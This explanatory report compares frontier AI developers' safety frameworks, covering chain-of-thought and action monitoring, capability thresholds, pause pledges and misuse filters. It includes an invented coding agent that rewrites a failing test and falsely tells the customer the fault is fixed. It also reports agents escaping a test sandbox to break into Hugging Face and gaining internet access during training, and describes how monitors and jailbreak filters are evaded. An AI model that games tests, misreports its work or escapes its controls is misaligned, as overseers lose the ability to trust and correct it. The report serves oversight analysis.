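# Frontier AI developers' safety frameworks compared: monitoring chain of thought and monitoring misuse after release

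## What is a frontier safety framework, and what can a developer monitor?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a company that builds highly capable AI models sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model poses them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most of them use what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". The developer sets a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability such as real help with building a biological weapon, and specifies safeguards for it. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the company has committed to putting the safeguards in place before it releases the model, and sometimes before it continues training.

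Monitoring is one of those safeguards, and it covers two different activities. A company can monitor its customers to find people who use a released model to do harm. It can also monitor the model itself for signs of misbehavior, partly by reading the reasoning that many current models write out before they act. The frameworks developed mainly around misuse by customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, notes that the frameworks put more weight on deliberate misuse than is usual in risk management in other sectors, such as aviation.

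### From voluntary policy to legal duty

The research organisation METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and the first such policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The earliest examples were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which both companies wrote voluntarily.

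Safety frameworks became close to an industry norm in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that signatories without a framework were to publish one before the next summit, in France. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and to explain how they would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold, they agreed not to develop or deploy the model. The commitments have a gap that matters for monitoring, because they contain nothing specific on companies' in-house use of their own models. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed this out at the time.

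Four more companies had signed by December 2025. That month, METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve included some safeguard against misuse of a released model. METR's table of covered threats lists misalignment or loss of control under that name for only three of them, Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI.

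By then legislators had begun to build on these documents. California enacted Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it applies in full to any "large frontier developer". *California SB 53* (2025), the text reproduced by the legal archive AGORA, defines this as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the riskiest general-purpose models, who can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories supply a framework to the EU's AI Office.

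Companies still write their own frameworks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, in ways some outsiders read as a weakening, no external body could object or demand reasons. Senate Bill 53 has narrowed that gap slightly by requiring large developers to review their frameworks every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, but nobody outside the company can veto a change. Frameworks also change quickly, so any comparison applies only to specific dated versions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was reworking its Preparedness Framework, a month after its AI agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test.

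### Who causes the harm, and where the model is running

Misuse is harm that a person does with a model's help. Misalignment is a model pursuing aims or taking actions that its developer and user did not intend. Both can lead to the same damage, such as a cyberattack, but they require different monitoring because the evidence of misuse lies with the user and the evidence of misalignment lies with the model.

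Misuse monitoring means checking requests, outputs and accounts for signs that people are using a model to do harm. To look for misalignment, developers can also examine the record of the model's actions, such as the commands it runs, the files it changes and the websites it contacts. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model looks for signs of misbehaviour in the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes while working towards an answer or action. Developers can also use an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical state. OpenAI uses probes as the lowest layer of the internal system it presents in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

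How well monitoring works depends on the model as much as on the monitor. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example that a model that states in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves this out.

Monitoring also varies by setting. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, in which it trains and tests the model in closed-off environments; internal deployment, in which its employees use the model for practical work; and external deployment, in which outside people and organisations can use it. It relies more heavily on monitoring and closed environments during training, when it is less sure how the model will behave. Other documents draw the lines differently. Senate Bill 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available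 to a third party and has separate provisions for internal use. A promise to monitor "deployed" models may therefore not cover models while only the company's staff and systems are using them, and these can include its most capable models.

### A faked test and a request for a weapon

Suppose a customer asks a coding agent to repair a program that miscalculates invoices. An automatic test compares the program's output with a set of correct invoices, and the test fails. After two failed repairs, the agent rewrites the test so that it passes no matter what the program returns, then tells the customer that the fault is fixed.

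The case is invented, but the behaviour is familiar to researchers. *HackTrace* (2026) explains in its review of earlier work that coding agents can manipulate the tests or the grading program, so a passing result does not prove that the task is finished. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI lists concealing obstacles to a task among the failures it tests for in its GPT-6.2 models.

A misuse filter would receive the customer's request and the agent's reply. It would let both through because the request is ordinary, the reply contains nothing dangerous and the account has a clean history. The filter would be working as designed, since no person here is trying to do harm.

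A monitor of actions has more evidence, because the log contains the change to the test file. But programmers often change tests for good reasons, such as when the test itself is wrong, and the monitor has to classify the change from the edit alone. A subtler agent could leave the test untouched and write the program to return the right totals only for the invoices in the test. This would be harder to detect, because the log would show an edit to the program, which is what the customer asked for. A second set of tests, hidden from the agent, would expose the trick. Researchers use hidden tests when they evaluate models, but a customer may not have any.

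The log omits the step between the failed repair and the edit. If the agent wrote in its reasoning at that step that it could not find the fault and would make the test pass anyway, a monitor that reads the reasoning can detect the intention in both versions of the story. This method depends on the agent writing such a sentence. In the experiments in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a monitor flagged cheating on coding tasks when the reasoning stayed detailed but missed it when the reasoning shrank to short phrases. An activation probe works without such a sentence because it reads the model's internal state. However, it produces only a score, with no explanation, so someone still has to find out what happened.

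In the opposite case, a user asks a chatbot for help in producing a biological weapon, and the model complies. The request and the answer are both evidence of misuse. A misuse monitor can also use the account's history, such as whether the same person has been refused before and has come back with a new cover story. An action monitor has nothing to examine in a plain conversation, because the model only answers. It becomes useful if the model works as an agent and starts searching for suppliers or placing orders.

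A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought for deception or hidden aims may raise no alarm when a user misuses the model, because the model is working openly on what the user asked for. The same text could still help a team looking for misuse, since a model often writes down what it thinks the user wants. A company may therefore read chains of thought to catch dangerous customers without having committed to reading them for misbehaviour by the model. A company that says only that it "monitors reasoning" could mean either.

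The Hugging Face break-in shows why the distinction matters in practice. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes an AI agent that left a supposedly isolated test environment in July and used stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. Because OpenAI was running a test, there was no customer account for a misuse team to suspend.

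### Three questions for every developer

The two cases suggest what to ask when a company announces that it monitors its models.

- What does it watch: the model's reasoning, its actions, or users' requests?
- Where does it watch: in training, in evaluation, in internal deployment or in external deployment?
- How firmly has it committed itself? It may have written that it "will" monitor, that it "may", or that it "explores" doing so, or it may monitor without having promised anything.

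The second question includes coverage, the share of a model's activity that a monitor examines. In November 2026, OpenAI said it monitors its frontier models across "most" internal and external deployment settings, and across "all" internal deployments that use tools. The settings left out of "most" could account for a great deal of activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company also monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and that reviewer models examine both reasoning and tool use. These statements describe practices, and a reader has to check a company's framework to see whether it has committed to continuing them.

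How firmly a framework commits its developer often depends on small differences in wording. In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we do not deploy" models above a certain threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. xAI's risk framework, which METR quoted at the same time, listed procedures that the company "may utilize". Amazon wrote that its development team "will apply appropriate safeguards", which commits the company to act but lets it decide which safeguards are appropriate.

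*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that existed at the time against 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The frameworks used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for the most important decisions, including pausing development, and companies tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of naming them. Safeguards against loss of control, which include most monitoring of reasoning, were among the weakest parts, and developers typically described open research directions there. The benchmark is severe for such a young field, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some discretion may be pragmatic while the technology is uncertain. The scores also predate the 2026 revisions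 and cover only the written frameworks, so a company may monitor more or less than its framework suggests.

### How far each document binds a company

Companies make statements about monitoring in several kinds of document, and how binding a statement is depends on which kind it appears in. The table lists these kinds from most to least binding under California's law.

| Document | What the company puts in it | If the company departs from it |
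|---|---|---|
| Legal filing, including a framework published to satisfy the law | Rules for its own future conduct, or risk assessments for a state office | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| Voluntary framework | Rules for its own future conduct | Damage to its reputation; legal effect uncertain |
| System card | Tests and safeguards for one model at release | False statements can bring a fine, but the next model may get different treatment |
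| Roadmap | Planned safety work, often with target dates | Outsiders can point to the missed date |
| Blog post | Current practice or intentions | The practice can change without notice |

The line between the top two rows is unclear. A company may keep its older voluntary policy and publish a separate document to satisfy Senate Bill 53, in which case the penalty most clearly applies to the separate document. But the act defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, so a voluntary policy could also qualify. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. The penalty may also encourage companies to write looser rules, because they can be fined for breaking their own.

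Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, but the act exempts these summaries from public-records requests. A system card is a public report on a model's tests and safeguards. A developer can use it as the transparency report that the act requires at each release, so it is good evidence of what the company did for that model, but it does not commit the company to doing the same again.

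Companies disclose the most about monitoring in roadmaps and blog posts, which also bind them the least. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of September 2026, describes structured safety arguments as an "aspirational north star", a goal that would be hard to breach. Posts still carry some legal risk, because Senate Bill 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Older consumer law also covers such statements. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and called its safety promises deceptive. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the claims are public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied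 that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The state has yet to prove its allegations.

A rule against deception punishes a company for describing monitoring that it does not do, but does not require it to keep monitoring. Under the act, a large developer that drops a practice it has mentioned only in a post does not have to explain why to the public. If the practice is in its framework and removing it is a material change, the developer must publish its reasons within 30 days.

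## Which capabilities trigger safeguards in each framework?

The frameworks tie safeguards to capability thresholds, so the thresholds a company chooses largely determine what kind of monitoring its framework can call for. A model that reaches a threshold for helping people build weapons needs safeguards against misuse by users, while one that reaches a threshold for evading human oversight needs safeguards against the model itself, which may include chain-of-thought monitoring.

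METR's December 2025 comparison lists capability thresholds among the frameworks' common elements, along with protection of model weights (the files that contain the trained model), deployment safeguards, and conditions for halting deployment or development. The companies agree much less on which capabilities should have thresholds.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, tracks three categories of capability and sets two levels in each. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new laws, and said the Preparedness Framework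 remained the foundation of its approach.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, governs the models that Google DeepMind builds. It has Critical Capability Levels for severe harm, and this version adds Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of 8 July, has four thresholds and does not grade them by severity.

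Meta's framework of February 2025 lists attack scenarios and rates a model High risk if it would significantly help with one, or Critical if it would uniquely enable one. xAI's framework of August 2025 sets limits on test results instead of levels of ability. It requires models to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests and to give dishonest answers in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a published test. Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks, both from February 2025, set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattack. Amazon's also covers automated AI research, and Microsoft's covers a broader category of advanced autonomy.

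| Risk | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Meta (2025) | xAI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps novices make known weapons. Critical: helps experts create new ones, or makes a weapon without human help | Critical and Tracked levels for help to actors with low to medium resources | One threshold for known weapons, one for novel weapons | High and Critical | Limit on answers to restricted requests |
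| Cyberattack | High and Critical | Critical level | None | High and Critical | Limit on answers to restricted requests |
| Automated AI research | High and Critical | Two Critical levels, acceleration and automation | One threshold | None | None |
| Manipulation | None since April 2025 | Critical level, exploratory | None | None | None |
| Misalignment or loss of control | No threshold; under research | Tracked level | One threshold, for AI in high-stakes settings | None | Limit on dishonest answers |

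OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. It now handles them through usage policies and misuse investigations. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change but noted that a chatbot's ability to persuade is not necessarily dangerous. Google kept a threshold for manipulation but warns that the threshold may change substantially because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

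Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is more surprising. Its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it handles other concerns through its usage policy and separate documents written for laws such as Senate Bill 53. OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it could break into many well-defended systems on its own, but that ability alone would not cross any of Anthropic's four thresholds.

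### What a model must be able to do

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity applies when a model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model can qualify by carrying out a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful software flaws. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks for them. It is also Critical if it can devise and execute a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from a high-level goal.

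Google's Tracked level for misalignment is called Stealth and Situational Awareness. It applies when a model understands its deployment setting and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without extra safeguards. The bar for evidence is low, because the threshold applies if Google cannot rule out serious trouble from the model were it misaligned, even if Google has not found that it is.

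Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. It also applies if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. By doubling, Anthropic means that two years of normal progress would happen in one. For example, if developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, the effective gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. Doubling the pace would raise the yearly gain to 9 × 9 = 81 times.

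In version 3.4, Anthropic added that the threshold has not been crossed if AI tools make research much faster than it would be without them but overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that figure compares progress with AI tools to progress without them, the near-doubling would not by itself meet Anthropic's test.

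OpenAI and Google measure automated research differently. OpenAI's Critical level requires a superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google's acceleration level requires that using a model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, but gives no figure. Its automation level requires a model that can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at roughly the same cost. One company could therefore declare a threshold crossed while the other, with an equally capable model, does not.

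### Safeguards against users or against the model

The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons mainly trigger safeguards against misuse by users. OpenAI requires these safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold to outsiders, and it also requires security against theft of the model. Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing protections, which include classifiers (smaller models that screen for dangerous content) and access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers. Google requires misuse safeguards only for external deployment. In its view, background checks and access restrictions already address the risk from its own staff.

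Safeguards against the model itself have narrower triggers. In OpenAI's main table of thresholds, only High capability in cybersecurity requires them, and only for "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI explains that a model skilled at hacking might get past the closed environments and monitors that OpenAI uses to control every other risk. But the requirement as worded doesn't cover training or evaluation, and the Hugging Face break-in began during an evaluation.

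In the same table, a model that is High in AI self-improvement, meaning that it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, requires only security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, pointed out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. However, a second table in OpenAI's framework lists long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long harmful operation without human direction, as an area of research. For this area, OpenAI proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at High or Critical in any category. OpenAI labels the report a "potential response", so it is a weaker commitment than those in the main table.

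Google's thresholds cover more of the company's own use of its models. Its Tracked level for misalignment and its two levels for automated research require a review of high-risk internal use, such as building Google's security infrastructure or automating AI research. Google lists chain-of-thought monitoring as a safeguard it could apply after such a review. It can also accept a model without further safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies.

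Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on how a model is used and what it can access, as well as on its abilities. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. At this threshold, the company plans to describe its monitoring and the remaining risk in public Risk Reports. At the threshold for automated research, it also promises to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems.

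Meta's 2025 framework sets thresholds only for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, so it gives the company no comparable reason to monitor the model itself. xAI addresses loss of control, but it relies on an honesty score from a fixed test, which provides little evidence about whether a model can evade a monitor during real work.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

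At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a model, and appropriate security while it develops one. At the Critical level, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Until OpenAI has specified what would meet a Critical standard, its framework requires it to "halt further development". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a person he designates makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision.

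Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its Critical levels so that it has time for a response plan before a model reaches them. Once a model reaches a Critical level, Google must produce a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before external release and, for automated research, before high-risk internal use. Google can continue developing the model without this approval. The only condition on development is that the model's weights are secure enough, which Google can satisfy by matching the security that other companies give to similar models.

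Anthropic no longer attaches an automatic stop to most of its thresholds. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must discuss whether it has crossed a threshold, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision.

The other companies mostly tie their thresholds to release. Under its 2025 framework, Amazon will not deploy a model above a critical threshold until it has put safeguards in place, and Microsoft's framework sets the same condition for models it rates high or critical. Meta went further in February 2025, promising not to release a model at High risk and to stop developing one at Critical risk.

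### Thresholds that companies have declared reached

In 2025 the declarations mainly concerned biological and chemical weapons, and they were precautionary. In May, Anthropic activated its stronger "ASL-3" protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, as High capability without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold in the same area, an early warning that comes before the Critical level.

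The most serious declaration so far concerned cyberattack. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical capability. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which describes Astra as the first model the company has placed at that level.

Astra was also the first test of the rule on halting development, and OpenAI applied it only in part. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, and many other workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. But some Astra training and evaluations went ahead because they already met the new security requirements. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the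 evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident, so the threshold alone does not fully explain the pause.

The sequence also exposed the framework's lack of specified safeguards for the Critical level, which *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had identified after the 2025 revision. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it promised to develop the framework further, but when it designated Astra two weeks later, it still referred to the 2025 version. It had introduced stricter isolation and monitoring in the meantime, but outsiders had no published standard for judging whether these were enough.

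Anthropic activated part of its policy in November 2026, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish report that relies on the Financial Times. Activating part of a policy does not necessarily mean declaring that a model has crossed a particular threshold. The report appeared alongside criticism of the race towards AI that can build itself from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk. This suggests, but does not establish, that the relevant capability was automated research.

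### How pause pledges came to depend on competitors

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause, then withdrew it in its original form. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), the first Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

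Anthropic replaced this in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, about which Anthropic writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for. In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

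Anthropic still pledges to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all relevant competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. Both pledges cover only models at the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that crosses only a biological weapons threshold triggers neither.

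The pledges also don't cover the situation Anthropic used to justify the change, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, as in any other outside the two pledges, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. If it goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must publish its comparison with them and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

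OpenAI had introduced a competitor clause a year earlier. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. Google's version has fewer conditions. When Google assesses the risk of releasing a model, it may consider whether a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards is already public. Its framework does not require Google to announce this or to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

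These clauses have a reasonable basis, because withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But they let every company cite another's lower standard to justify lowering its own. OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which limits how far standards can fall but doesn't stop them from falling. A company can also misjudge its competitors, because it usually cannot inspect their internal safeguards.

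The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has broader complaints about Anthropic's strategy, which the blogger thezvi relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). One is that the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered by listing costly choices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting Senate Bill 53. Those examples are evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts a commercial loss for safety, but they do not replace a rule that outsiders could use to predict when it will do so again.

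Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. Anthropic therefore aims for a "race to the top", in which it sets an example and other companies copy it to compete for staff and customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), thezvi replies that Anthropic's participation also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate, and that a company can set an example from second place. They disagree about whether good practice within a race can keep the risk low. If it can, staying at the front may be worth a weaker pause pledge; otherwise, the pledge was the more valuable part of the policy.

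Companies have since paused for reasons unrelated to their thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training used a network flaw to gain limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report. The Straits Times reported in November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security. Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. A company can therefore slow down without a binding pledge, but it alone decides when and for how long.

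OpenAI has proposed that all leading developers observe the same thresholds, to remove the competitive penalty. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) describes the plan of 30 November, under which developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before moving past each level of capability. For the first level, they would have to show that they could monitor their systems' behaviour well enough. OpenAI's own framework of April 2025 does not attach that condition to any threshold.

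## What does monitoring for misuse after release cover, and what does it miss?

Monitoring a released model for misuse starts with automatic filters that act while the model is writing, and it can end with a ban or a report to the authorities. It works best when the company can store and compare conversations, but many business customers do not want this. The company cannot monitor use of the model when people run a copy on their own computers.

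### From filter to ban

Anthropic outlined its monitoring system in October 2024, in a non-binding plan for the ASL-3 protections it activated in May 2025. The plan uses classifiers to check both the user's request and the model's answer. The classifier on the answer updates its score with each token, or fragment of text, so the system can interrupt a dangerous reply partway through.

These filters have to be fast because the user is waiting. A slower check runs after the reply. In Anthropic's example, a small, cheap model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a more capable one.

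Companies check for misuse in stages because a single filter can produce far more false alarms than real cases. In an invented example, a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter catches 95 of those and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless conversations. Reviewers then receive about 10,000 false alarms along with the 95 real cases, so fewer than 1% of the flags are real. If a second check removes 99% of the false alarms and keeps the real cases, about 195 flags remain and nearly half are real.

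OpenAI says it automatically blocks unsafe requests and answers "when possible" and escalates the rest to human reviewers. To support this work, it keeps logs of business customers' traffic for up to 30 days by default. These logs may include prompts, answers and the classifiers' verdicts. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people.

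Reviewers also look for patterns across an account's conversations, because a careful attacker may never send an obviously dangerous request. Someone planning an attack on a company's network could ask for each step separately, as if it were routine maintenance. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists three signs that appear only when a company compares conversations: repeated probing of the safeguards, coordination between accounts, and threats disguised as ordinary research.

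Companies also verify some users' identities so that they can relax filters for people such as security researchers, who need answers that would be blocked for the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 generally but limited the related Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI calls its approach "controlled acceleration", which gives trusted defenders advanced capabilities while OpenAI continues to monitor use and can still intervene. Verification also makes bans more effective, since a banned user can otherwise open a new account.

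Finally, the company can block an account or a whole organisation, alert law enforcement, and fix the weakness the user exploited. Anthropic planned to retrain its classifiers quickly whenever someone found a new jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Companies mostly decide for themselves what to report, but US law requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

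### What the frameworks require

OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches its High level in cybersecurity or in biology and chemistry, but it does not strictly require monitoring. It must show that it has dealt with every plausible known route to severe harm, using at least one of three arguments: that users cannot get the dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them before they did too much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. A strong enough case for the first or third argument could therefore replace monitoring on a given route.

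OpenAI's framework is more useful on how to test a monitor. It suggests measuring how many harmful cases the monitor catches, how many of its alarms are correct, how quickly staff respond, and how many accounts testers can create without detection. But it calls all these measures illustrative and sets no passing scores. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that, without a stated level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

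OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* relies more directly on monitoring after release. It lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations among the ways OpenAI learns whether it needs further safeguards. For harmful manipulation, such as covert political campaigns, OpenAI believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, so a monitoring failure matters more for that risk.

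For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain at least its existing protections, while Google requires a safety case at a Critical level but does not specify how much it must rely on monitoring. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes continuous monitoring by automated systems and human reviewers, who also use logs, user feedback and tips from social media and trusted partners. Google says this work detects misuse of "our consumer products", which may not include services that other businesses build on its models.

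### How well it works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the most thorough public test of the filters. They trained classifiers on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden requests, mainly about dangerous chemistry and biology. They offered a reward to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make the protected model answer all ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts, none of the 183 participants succeeded.

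That early version blocked too many harmless requests to be practical, so the team built a lighter one and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The protection raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing cost of running the model by 23.7%.

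In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels in under a week, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The filters make an attack take more time and effort, but a determined person can still get through, which is why the later stages exist. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes a successor that screens all traffic with checks that need little compute, including activation probes, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. This system refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

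OpenAI published a comparable figure in its system card for the o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025. Testers spent about 1,000 hours producing dangerous conversations about biology, and a simulation of the company's monitor blocked 98.7% of them. OpenAI acknowledged that the test did not account for people who rephrase a request after a refusal. If each rephrased attempt independently had a 1.3% chance of passing, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 50% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why a company also needs to detect repeated blocked attempts by the same user.

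The developers' threat reports describe misuse that their filters did not stop. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations. They broke the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model they worked for a security firm that was testing defences. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work.

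Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, then spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts, notifying victims and working with the authorities. Checks on single requests had failed, but the wider pattern of requests revealed the group. The attackers had already broken into a small number of their targets.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began publishing threat reports in February 2024. A month later, Google's threat intelligence team described attackers who persuaded Gemini to help by posing as students in a hacking competition. These cases show that monitoring catches real criminals and spies, but not what share of them it catches, because a company can count only the operations it finds. A rise in reported cases could mean better monitoring, more misuse, or both.

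### Where misuse monitoring overlaps with monitoring the model

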